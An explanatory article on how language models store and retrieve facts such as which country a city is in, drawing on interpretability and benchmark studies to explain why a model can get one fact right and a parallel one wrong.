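# Why a language model can recall that Paris is in France and fail to recall that Ottawa is in Canada

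## What does it mean for a model to know that a city is in a country?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When an assistant answers a factual question without a search engine, the answer comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers call this factual recall. A model can give the right country for one city and the wrong country for another, even though the two questions differ by a single word. Paris and Ottawa are examples here, but any two cities would do.

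"Know" is a loose word here, because nobody can open a model's weights and find the sentence "Ottawa is in Canada". Every claim about what a model knows rests on observations, such as which continuations of a prompt get a high probability and, for observers with access to the weights, what numbers the model computes in between.

### From "Ottawa is in" to "Canada"

When a model is given the prompt "Ottawa is in", software first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A common word is often one token, and a rarer word is often several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but each model splits text differently. For simplicity, we assume that "Ottawa", "is" and "in" are one token each. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and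 passes the three vectors through a stack of layers. The most common design for such a stack is the transformer.

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update in layer ℓ like this (leaving out a rescaling step):

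h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part consists of many attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head gives each available position a weight, transforms the vectors there, and adds their weighted sum to the current stream. The position of "in" can therefore draw on the position of "Ottawa". Positions can't draw on later ones, so the model computes the same thing at "Ottawa" whether the text continues with "is in", "is the capital of" or "is colder than Paris".

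The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time, comparing the vector there with many stored patterns. Each pattern belongs to a hidden unit, or neuron, which adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the strength of the match. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers came to liken this to a key-value memory, in which the pattern is the key and the added vector is the value. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron that matches "Ottawa" and adds a push towards "Canada" would be a simplification. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account of how a model recalls a whole fact, in which MLP layers at the name "Michael Jordan" retrieve "basketball" and an attention head carries it to the end of the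 sentence.

At the last position, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose there are only three candidates, with invented logits of 5 for "Canada", 4 for "Ontario" and 3 for "the". Their probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If some component adds 1.5 to the logit of "Ontario", the logit of "Canada" is still 5, but its probability drops to 36%, and "Ontario" leads with 59%. A component can do this because the final vector is a sum, so each head and each neuron makes its own contribution to each logit.

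### What training rewards

In the long first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights solely to make each token in a huge collection of text more probable given the tokens before it. Later stages also reward whole answers that human or automatic graders prefer. Both kinds of training reward the model's output without specifying how the model should produce it. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

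A language model is trained to predict text, and nothing in that objective refers to cities or countries. Training on the phrase "in Ottawa, Canada, on Tuesday" strengthens whatever helps the model predict "Canada" at that point, while a hockey report about the Ottawa Senators strengthens something else. Training might produce an internal table of cities and countries if that were a good way to predict text, but it doesn't have to. Nor does the model have to handle Ottawa the way it handles Paris, whereas in a gazetteer a lookup that works for one row works for every row. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models meet the standard of a proper database, in which different queries for the same fact draw on one source and return the same result. They found that the models mostly do not.

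### A fact in three parts

Researchers usually split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. "Ottawa is in Canada" becomes (Ottawa, is in, Canada). Parallel facts share the relation and differ in the subject, so (Paris, is in, France) is parallel to (Ottawa, is in, Canada).

"Ottawa is the capital of Canada" states a different relation from "Ottawa is in Canada", so it is a different fact. People often treat the two as one because a capital is nearly always in the country it governs, so anyone who has learned the first fact can infer the second. A model may not make that inference. It could also complete "Ottawa is in" with "Canada" and still name Toronto as the capital. A test that asks for capitals therefore doesn't directly measure whether a model has learned where the cities are.

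It also matters whether the question goes forward, from Ottawa to Canada, or in reverse, from Canada to Ottawa. Elhelo and colleagues cite earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to infer that B is A, a failure now known as the reversal curse. The reverse question is fair for capitals, because Canada has only one, but awkward for location. "A city in Canada is" has hundreds of correct endings, so the answer "Montreal" is no evidence of whether the model knows that Ottawa is in Canada.

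### Five ways to ask

The same location fact can go into several formats. The last column below shows how one imaginary model might do.

| Format | Prompt | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "Ottawa is in" | "Ontario": wrong, if the marking scheme wants a country |
| Question | "Which country is Ottawa in?" | "Canada": right |
| True or false | "Ottawa is in Canada. True or false?" | "True": right, but it also accepts "Ottawa is in Norway" |
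| Multiple choice | "Ottawa is in: Canada, Kenya, Peru or Japan?" | "Canada": right, perhaps by elimination |
| Reverse question | "Name ten cities in Canada" | Ten real Canadian cities, with Ottawa missing |

Guessing gets about 50% of true-or-false items and 25% of four-option items right, so a correct answer on either is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer to an open-ended question. A model can also get items right by habit, such as always answering "true" or always choosing the first option. To guard against this, Elhelo and colleagues pair each subject with a true and a false statement, and put the correct option in every position on the list.

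The split in the table is invented, but real models show similar ones. Elhelo and colleagues took 230 facts, such as which country a landmark is in or which city is a country's capital, and put each into six formats with ten wordings per format. They tested 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and recorded when it first got each fact reliably right in each format. If all formats drew on one store, a fact that the model could already supply in one format should also be available in any other format it could handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format that could be tested, the fact had not appeared by the expected stage. For a larger model with 32 billion weights, the share was 50.3%. These figures depend somewhat on definitions. The model counted as able to handle a format once it got a quarter of the facts right, which is a low bar. With a stricter threshold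 for "reliably", the larger model's share fell to 33.5%, which is still a lot if all formats draw on one store. Facts that the model could already produce freely also carried over to other formats much more often than facts it could only pick out of a list.

Even within one format, a change of wording can make a model fail to recall a fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model, Pythia-410M, the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Prompted with "The capital of X is", the model gave the right capital 99.5% of the time. Prompted with "- Capital of X:", as in a list, it never did. An identical model, first trained on other facts in five different forms and then taught the new capitals in the same way, was right 97.7% of the time on the list prompt. Pythia-410M is tiny by present standards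 and the countries were fictional, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a large assistant answering questions about real countries. But the result does show that one failed prompt doesn't prove a model lacks the fact.

### Four things that "failing" can mean

If a model gives the wrong country for Ottawa, it may never have stored the fact, because no training text linked Ottawa to Canada strongly enough to leave a usable trace in the weights. This is hard to establish, since however many prompts fail, a different wording might still work.

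Alternatively, the weights may hold the link but the prompt does not bring it out, as happened with the list prompts of Jang and colleagues. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, such as the text it was learned from. A wrong answer about an encoded fact is a recall failure.

In another case, the prompt does elicit the link between Ottawa and Canada, and "Canada" gets a high logit, but another answer gets a higher one. The output looks the same as it would if the model lacked the link. Only the scores below the top answer reveal the difference, and users of a chat assistant rarely see those.

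The test may also be at fault. There is an Ottawa in Illinois and a Paris in Texas, so "the United States" is a defensible answer to either question. "Ottawa is in" also has many good continuations that are not countries, such as "Ontario", "the" and "talks with". Ferrando and colleagues note that tokens with the same meaning often compete for probability, which lowers the score of each. A more specific prompt helps: Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, contrast "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of", and the second pattern would rule out "Ontario". Another option is to rank the right answer against a fixed list of candidates, as Jang and colleagues did with 2,000 capitals, alongside a count of exact answers.

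### Two ways of looking inside

Prompts alone often cannot separate these cases, so researchers also examine the vectors between input and output.

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run, to see whether it causes the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the method with the Colosseum and the Louvre, and it works the same way for cities. A researcher runs the model on "Paris is in" and saves the residual stream at "Paris" after some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "Ottawa is in", replaces the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one, and compares the logits of "France" and "Canada". If "France" now has the higher logit, the saved vector was sufficient to change the answer to France. The researcher then repeats the test at other layers and positions. Lincroft and colleagues show a case in which a vector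 taken at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, placed in a prompt about the Colosseum, changed the prediction from Rome to Paris.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn against confusing sufficiency with necessity. To test for necessity, researchers do the reverse and replace a value in a working run with one from a different run. If two components can each supply "Canada" alone, replacing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and both look irrelevant. If the answer needs both, restoring only one in a broken run does not recover it. The method also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so a swap between Paris and Ottawa cannot reveal the parts that handle "is in", which appears in both. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the measure of success or the way the prompt is corrupted could lead to quite different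 conclusions about which components matter. The evidence can still be strong with decent controls. Jang and colleagues took the failing list prompt and replaced the vector just before the answer with the one from the successful wording. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%, while a random vector of the same size produced no improvement.

To find out what information a model's internal vectors contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from those vectors. Here, a researcher would collect the vectors at the names of many cities, label each with its country, train the probe on most of them, and see whether it outputs "Canada" for the vector at "Ottawa", which it has not seen. The researcher has to think of the property beforehand, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, treats as an inherent limit. A probe that succeeds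 may have detected only something correlated with being Canadian, such as features shared by North American cities, or it may be flexible enough to fit almost any labels. To check for that flexibility, researchers train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

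Sharkey and colleagues caution that a probe detects correlation, and that later layers may never use the information it finds. If a probe reads "Canada" from the vector at "Ottawa" but the model answers "Norway", the link between city and country was probably present at that point in the run. Testing whether that link affected the answer requires an intervention such as patching.

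## Do models really get one such fact right and its twin wrong?

Yes, and the plainest evidence comes from giving a model the same prompt about many countries and counting the misses. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) did this with 31 openly available models, from GPT-2 (2019) to the recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, ranging in size from 124 million to 32 billion weights. Each model had to continue "The capital of X is" for 218 countries. The models with at least 1.4 billion weights named the right capital at least 85% of the time. A model at exactly 85% still misses about 33 countries, even though only the country's name changes from one prompt to the next.

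Some of those misses may not be gaps in knowledge. The researchers counted an answer as right if the capital's name appeared in the model's first ten tokens, so "The capital of Canada is a city of about a million people" would count as a miss. They also report only overall rates, not which countries each model missed.

The same models did far worse on some other relations. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights scored 0% when asked who wrote each of 500 books, so a small model's score on capitals is a poor guide to its score on authors. Fouilhé and colleagues tested six relations: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' headquarters and founders. Across all six, the Pythia models' scores rose from 13% at 160 million weights to 53% at 12 billion, and the best Ministral-3 base model reached 78%.

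They also compared the probability of the right answer with that of one random wrong answer. Every model gave the right answer the higher probability at least 50% of the time on every relation. They take this as a sign that the weights favour the right link even when the model can't produce it. But guessing would also score 50%, so a score near 50% isn't evidence either way.

### When the prompt contains a false capital

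Contradicting a fact in the prompt is one way to test how firmly a model has learned it, which a correct answer alone doesn't show. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The answer "Warsaw" comes from the model's training, and "London" comes from the prompt. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, which they gave to GPT-2 and to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

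Pythia's training text is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each country and capital appeared in its 210 million documents. The more often a country appeared, the more often Pythia gave the real capital. A familiar false capital, such as Beijing, overrode the real capital less often than an obscure one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models gave the real capital more often, first only for common countries and then, as size increased, for rarer ones.

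Yu and colleagues also found individual attention heads that promoted either the real capital or the false one. Their most successful intervention, weakening one head, raised the share of false capitals to 88% and cut the share of real ones to 4%. Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work by Li and colleagues in which such heads switched roles when the conflict changed slightly, so their roles may not be fixed.

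Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on their 31 models, with 47,299 prompts about capitals. Most of these models have private training data, so the researchers estimated each country's frequency from a general word list based on web pages, Wikipedia and news. They sorted the countries into ten groups from rarest to most frequent. They counted a model as showing the frequency effect if frequency had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the share of prompts on which the model named the real capital, and if that share was at least five percentage points higher for the most frequent group than for the rarest. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. The table gives the share for five of the models.

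| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Fifth tenth | Most frequent tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 37.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 5.9% | 65.9% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct-14B | 62.6% | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 12.6% | 9.3% |

In Pythia-12B the effect is huge. In Ministral-3 Instruct-14B only the rarest countries stand out, and the two largest Qwen3 models show no effect. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the Qwen3 results. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia, so even rare countries may have appeared often enough for it to store their capitals well. Alternatively, the word list may be a bad match for Qwen3's training text.

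A third possibility is that the test left no room for an effect. Qwen3-14B named the real capital less than 3% of the time in every group, and a rate that low can't fall much further for rare countries. With a different wording, the same model named the real capital 95% of the time, so it had clearly learned most of the capitals. Qwen3-32B's rate was higher but still low throughout, between 9% and 16%.

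Answering "London" is hardly a recall failure when the prompt has just supplied it. Developers may want a model to accept such statements, since facts change after training ends. Later stages of training also change how often a model gives the real answer. On capitals, the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave it 41 points more often than the base versions, while Qwen3's later training lowered its rate by 10 points. Those stages are unlikely to have added or erased so many capitals. The false-capital test therefore measures both how firmly a model stores a fact and how readily it goes along with the prompt, without separating them.

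### Well-known and obscure subjects

Frequency also matters when nothing in the prompt is false. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older findings. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents that contained the relevant entity. Mallen and colleagues (2023) built PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. They found that models could reliably recall facts only about the popular subjects and needed to look up text for the rest. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

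Smith and colleagues tested whether frequency still matters in newer and larger models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. An automated system then compared each reference with library catalogues and scored its title, authors, year and other details. For the main analysis they used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and fitted this formula:

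quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights in the model, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how much training text covered it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit sets the constants α, β and γ. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 has the same effect inside the brackets as going from 100,000 to a million. On a straight-line version of the fit, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08. In the Llama family, ten times as many weights raised it by about 0.22.

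The two quantities explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and between 74% and 94% within single families. That is a lot for such a simple formula, but it applies to whole topics, so it can't predict which of two equally well-covered facts a model will miss. The models also chose which references to list, so they could pick the most famous.

### The same fact in other words

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer. Elazar and colleagues studied this in 2021 with ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased prompts for the same facts, and many others have since found similar effects.

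In their experiment with fictional capitals, Jang and colleagues found that small differences in wording can determine whether a model recalls a fact. The model trained only on "The capital of X is Y" was right 88.5% of the time after "The capital city of X is", but only 3.9% of the time after "X's capital is". The last few words before the answer mattered most. In a test of 16 wordings, accuracy was 2% when only the final word matched the training sentence and 97% when the final four did. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage to the start of the prompt did not change which wordings worked.

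Fouilhé and colleagues tested five wordings after a false capital, with 2,000 prompts for each. Qwen3-14B gave the real capital 0.0% of the time when the prompt ended in the question-and-answer form, 71% when it ended in "The capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country), and 95% when it ended in "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This 95-point difference appears in the body of their paper. The abstract's lower figure, "up to 80", probably comes from a separate test on the Pythia models, where wording changed the share of false capitals by at least 80 points. Perhaps "of course" makes common knowledge a more likely continuation, but they did not establish which feature of the wording caused the difference.

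The false capital makes this test harder than ordinary use. Still, anyone who compares two parallel facts should word both prompts the same way, and preferably repeat the comparison with several wordings.

### The same question about different countries

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) came close to a Paris–Ottawa comparison with current models. It tested eight models on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most were about population and health, and a typical one concerned the total fertility rate. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria, 49% on the UK and 50% on the US. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the UK and US questions but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones.

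The 100 questions are not independent, though, because a single survey report supplied 81 of the Nigerian answers. A failure to learn that report could account for much of the gap. Claude Opus 5 also graded all the answers, including its own, and no human checked the grades.

Scores also fell when the researchers asked in Yorùbá, from an average of 49% to 28% on UK questions and from 20% to 11% on Nigerian ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 could still recall nearly all of their British and American facts when asked in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 could recall about a third of theirs. Letting the models answer in English barely changed the Nigerian scores. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that most of the missing Nigerian facts are absent from the models. They may be right, but failed prompts alone can't prove that a fact is absent.

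Other studies find regional gaps without using matched questions. *TiEBe* (2025) tested nine models on notable events around the world, and they recalled more about richer countries. The rank correlation between accuracy and a country's GDP was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-4.1, the best of the nine and now an old model, also had large regional gaps. *CARTE* (2026) found gaps within a single country, France. Models from three families all did better on the capital region and on national matters than on the other regions.

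Models don't always do better on questions about rich countries. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), Velvet-14B got 66% of trivia questions about Africa right, but only 59% for Europe and 62% for North America. Each continent had different questions, so the African ones may have been easier. This makes the matched questions from Afolabi and colleagues more informative, despite their flaws.

### Do current models fail on Ottawa?

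Ottawa is only an illustration of the pattern. None of these studies reports a model failing on it, and a leading model of late 2026 would very probably get it right. Afolabi and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, and it correctly answered 97.7% of 642 questions about politics, a category that includes capitals and leaders. They give no separate score for capitals, but English text mentions Canada far more often than most of those countries, so a miss on Canada's capital would be surprising.

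The evidence on whether models can recall that Ottawa is in Canada is less direct, because Yu and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues asked only for capitals. A model that names the capitals of 200 countries probably also knows where those cities are, but that is an inference.

The facts that current models miss are mostly more obscure, and many are numbers. On the same 54 countries, Claude Opus 5 got 26.0% of 5,358 statistical questions right. Afolabi and colleagues mention a similar split in LocalBench, an earlier test on US counties, where accuracy was 56.8% on narrative questions and below 15.5% on numerical ones. They suspect that the format of official statistics is the cause, because the figures are in tables inside PDF reports while training text is mostly prose, but they have not tested this.

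General tests of short factual answers contain many questions of this kind. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions drawn from an earlier OpenAI set, including one about the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim and another about the longitude of Lilongwe. A model may well know that Lilongwe is the capital of Malawi and still get its longitude wrong. The earlier set also had 119 parallel questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, but Haas and colleagues removed most such near-duplicates.

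Scores on this test have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer test of knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October 2026, at 68%. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models of early 2025 had failed, and Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, so these scores don't mean that the best models get a third of ordinary questions wrong.

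A low score can also come from caution, because "I don't know" counts as not correct, just as naming the wrong city does. The research organisation Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that when it ran the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

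## What happens inside a model when it recalls where a city is?

When a model completes "Ottawa is in" with "Canada", it predicts the country at the position of "in", where the vector starts with no information about Ottawa. The model therefore has to link Ottawa to Canada somewhere, and attention heads have to carry information about either the city or the country to that position. Researchers have traced this route in some detail since 2022, though mostly in small models and almost always with facts the model gets right.

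### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced an early method, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It is a kind of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same prompt.

In the clean run, the model reads "Ottawa is in", and the researcher saves the residual stream at every layer and position. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vector for "Ottawa" before the first layer, which makes the city unrecognisable and lowers the probability of "Canada". The restored run has the same noise, but the researcher puts back one saved vector at one layer and position. If "Canada" becomes probable again, that vector contained enough information to recover the answer.

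In an invented example, "Canada" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 2% in the corrupted run and 31% in a restored run. Restoring the vector has recovered half of the lost probability, or 29 of 58 percentage points. The researcher repeats the restored run for every combination of layer and token position, which takes 144 runs for three tokens and 48 layers. The results map where restoring helps.

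Restoring the last position in a late layer helps because the answer has already arrived there. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the last token of the subject in a much earlier layer also helped a lot, and they traced this effect to the MLP layers. They concluded that these layers look up facts about the subject and add them to the vector at its last token. Since the vector at "Ottawa" can't depend on the words that follow, the model would have to look up many facts at once.

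Causal tracing finds vectors that are sufficient to restore an answer. It doesn't show how the information got into them or how later layers use it. It also doesn't reliably show which weights to change. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing weights elsewhere could also change a fact. Another weakness is that the noise gives the model an input unlike anything in training.

### Three steps from the city to the country

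Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the remaining steps of recall in GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they used only prompts that it completed correctly, about 1,200 in all, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

They divided recall into three steps. For our prompt, early MLP layers would first add known attributes of Ottawa to the vector at "Ottawa", a step called subject enrichment. Information about the relation, "is in", would then reach the last position. Finally, attention heads at the last position would extract "Canada" from the enriched vector. In our prompt, the last position is already part of the relation, but in "Ottawa is a city in the country of", attention heads would have to move information about "country" to the last position.

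Geva and colleagues examined a vector partway through a run by multiplying it by the model's final matrix, as if the current layer were the last one, and looking at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment can evidently add a neighbouring country as well as the right one, so something later in the model has to select between them.

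Geva and colleagues then counted how many of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2, the average of the subject's initial token vectors gave a share of only about 4%. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers, the share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention instead lowered it by less than 30%. The count includes any uncommon word from the paragraphs, even if it isn't a true attribute of the subject, but this can't explain why switching off MLP layers lowered the share so much more than switching off attention.

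For the other two steps, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, in nine neighbouring layers at a time for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject. The test is limited because information may already have moved between positions in layers below the block.

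They also looked at which parts of the model deliver the answer. They counted an extraction whenever a layer's attention output, converted into logits by itself, gave the model's final answer the highest score. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68% of the prompts, compared with 31% for MLP outputs. At the layers where attention extracted the answer from the subject's vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th in that vector on average, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute.

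If extraction depends on enrichment, attention should do worse when the subject's vector is less enriched. Geva and colleagues tested this by patching, giving the attention heads in later layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before enrichment was complete. The rate of extraction fell by up to 50%. Patching early vectors at other positions had a weaker effect. This is good evidence that enrichment at "Ottawa" matters for the answer at "in", although extraction often succeeded even with the early vectors.

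Attention heads fetch facts stored in the MLP layers, but they also seem to store some facts themselves. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly linked a token of the subject to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads.

A model that misses Ottawa could go wrong at any of the three steps. The vector at "Ottawa" might contain too little about Canada, the relation might not reach the last position properly, or the heads might extract something else. Geva and colleagues' experiments can't show which failure is most common, because they left out prompts that the models got wrong.

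### Adding up partial answers

In Geva and colleagues' account, information about the relation selects the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that much of this selection is less precise. Many attention heads promote a range of answers, and the right one scores highest because several sources promote it.

They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and a hand-written set of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Since the final vector is a sum, they could use direct logit attribution, which multiplies each head's output by the final matrix to show how much the head added to each logit. A head's output is also a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could separate the contribution of the subject's tokens from that of the relation's tokens.

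A head counted as a subject head if, averaged over prompts with the same relation, more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer came from the subject as from the relation. It counted as a relation head if more than ten times as much came from the relation as from the subject, and as a mixed head otherwise.

Subject heads extract particular kinds of attribute from the enriched vector, even when the question is about something else. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the logit of "basketball". Relation heads raise the logits of many answers of the right type. After "has the capital city", they raised the logits of many cities, in much the same pattern whichever country the prompt named. When the researchers patched the strongest relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads barely depend on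 the subject. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation, and MLP layers also raise the logits of many answers that fit the relation.

For the Colosseum, subject heads might promote "Rome" and "Italy", while relation heads promote "Spain" and "Italy", so only "Italy" gets a boost from both. Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive when several components independently raise the right answer, differ in which other tokens they raise, and together favour the right answer, even if some of them would rank another token first on their own.

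The table illustrates this for Paris and Ottawa with invented numbers. The rival in both cases is "America", since both cities have namesakes in the United States.

| Added by | Paris: France | Paris: America | Ottawa: Canada | Ottawa: America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
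| Logit | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

The relation heads add 2.0 to the logit of every country after both prompts, so the gaps between countries come entirely from the subject heads and mixed heads. "France" leads "America" by 5.0, while "Canada" leads it by only 0.7. If the only candidates were the correct country and "America", "France" would have a probability of 99% and "Canada" 67%.

A boost that is the same for every country can't change whether "Canada" ranks above "America", but it can lift both above tokens that aren't countries. Suppose "the" has a logit of 4.0 after either prompt. Without the relation heads, the logit for "France" would drop to 7.0 and the model would still predict it, but the logit for "Canada" would drop to 3.5 and the model would predict "the" instead.

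A small bias in the relation heads could also change the model's answer for one city but not another. Chughtai and colleagues found that each relation head promotes some answers more than others, in a way that varies little with the subject. Suppose the relation heads add 3.0 to America rather than 2.0. France still scores higher than America, by 9.0 to 5.0, but Canada now scores lower, by 5.5 to 5.8. The subject heads still add more to Canada than to America, so the model gets Ottawa wrong even though it has the link between the city and the country.

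It is unclear whether real misses happen this way, because Chughtai and colleagues only used prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, usually the first. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Direct logit attribution also counts only what a component adds at the last position, so it assigns zero to the enrichment at "Ottawa", even if the heads depend on it heavily.

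The two accounts may be compatible, because Geva and colleagues counted extractions from a layer's total attention output, which is the sum of the outputs of all its heads. That total could rank "Italy" highest even if one head's output ranked "Rome" highest and another's ranked "Spain" highest.

### A late step in the MLP layers

Lv and colleagues (2024) give late MLP layers a larger role. In their account of "The capital of France is", attention heads bring "France" to the last position. MLP layers then strengthen or erase what each head has brought, and a deep MLP layer adds a vector that moves the prediction from "France" towards "Paris". They compare this to applying a function, get_capital, to the country.

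For our prompt, the heads would bring "Ottawa" to the last position, and an MLP layer there would turn it into "Canada". In Geva and colleagues' version, the model looks up the country at "Ottawa" and then moves it to the last position. A model could well use both routes. Geva and colleagues also found some signs of lookup at the last position. In about a tenth of the GPT-2 prompts where an MLP layer extracted the answer, no attention layer had done so.

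If a model looks up the country late, it can still recall that Ottawa is in Canada despite a weak vector at "Ottawa", as long as the attention heads can carry the city's identity forward. But recall can then also fail if the late MLP layer hasn't learned to map that city to its country.

### From Dallas to Austin

When a question depends on two facts, researchers can look inside the model for the intermediate answer. For example, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" depends on the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas, so a model that works through the two facts should represent Texas internally.

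In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this step in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They used attribution graphs, which show the internal units that matter for one answer and how much each unit affects the next. Their graph had a group of units for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin.

These units belong to a cross-layer transcoder, an extra network that Lindsey and colleagues trained to imitate the model's MLP layers using a much larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Researchers usually find these units, called features, easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. But the imitation is imperfect, so the graph needs error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Features also don't always match concepts one to one, because training may split a concept among several features or let a narrow feature absorb part of a broader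 one.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the Dallas study without learned features. They used the neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and scored each one like this:

score(v) = activation of v × ∂m/∂v

Here m is the sum of the model's five highest logits, and ∂m/∂v is how fast that sum changes with the neuron's activation. The researchers calculated this rate on a simplified copy of the model in which some parts, including the attention weights, stay fixed. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of m, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

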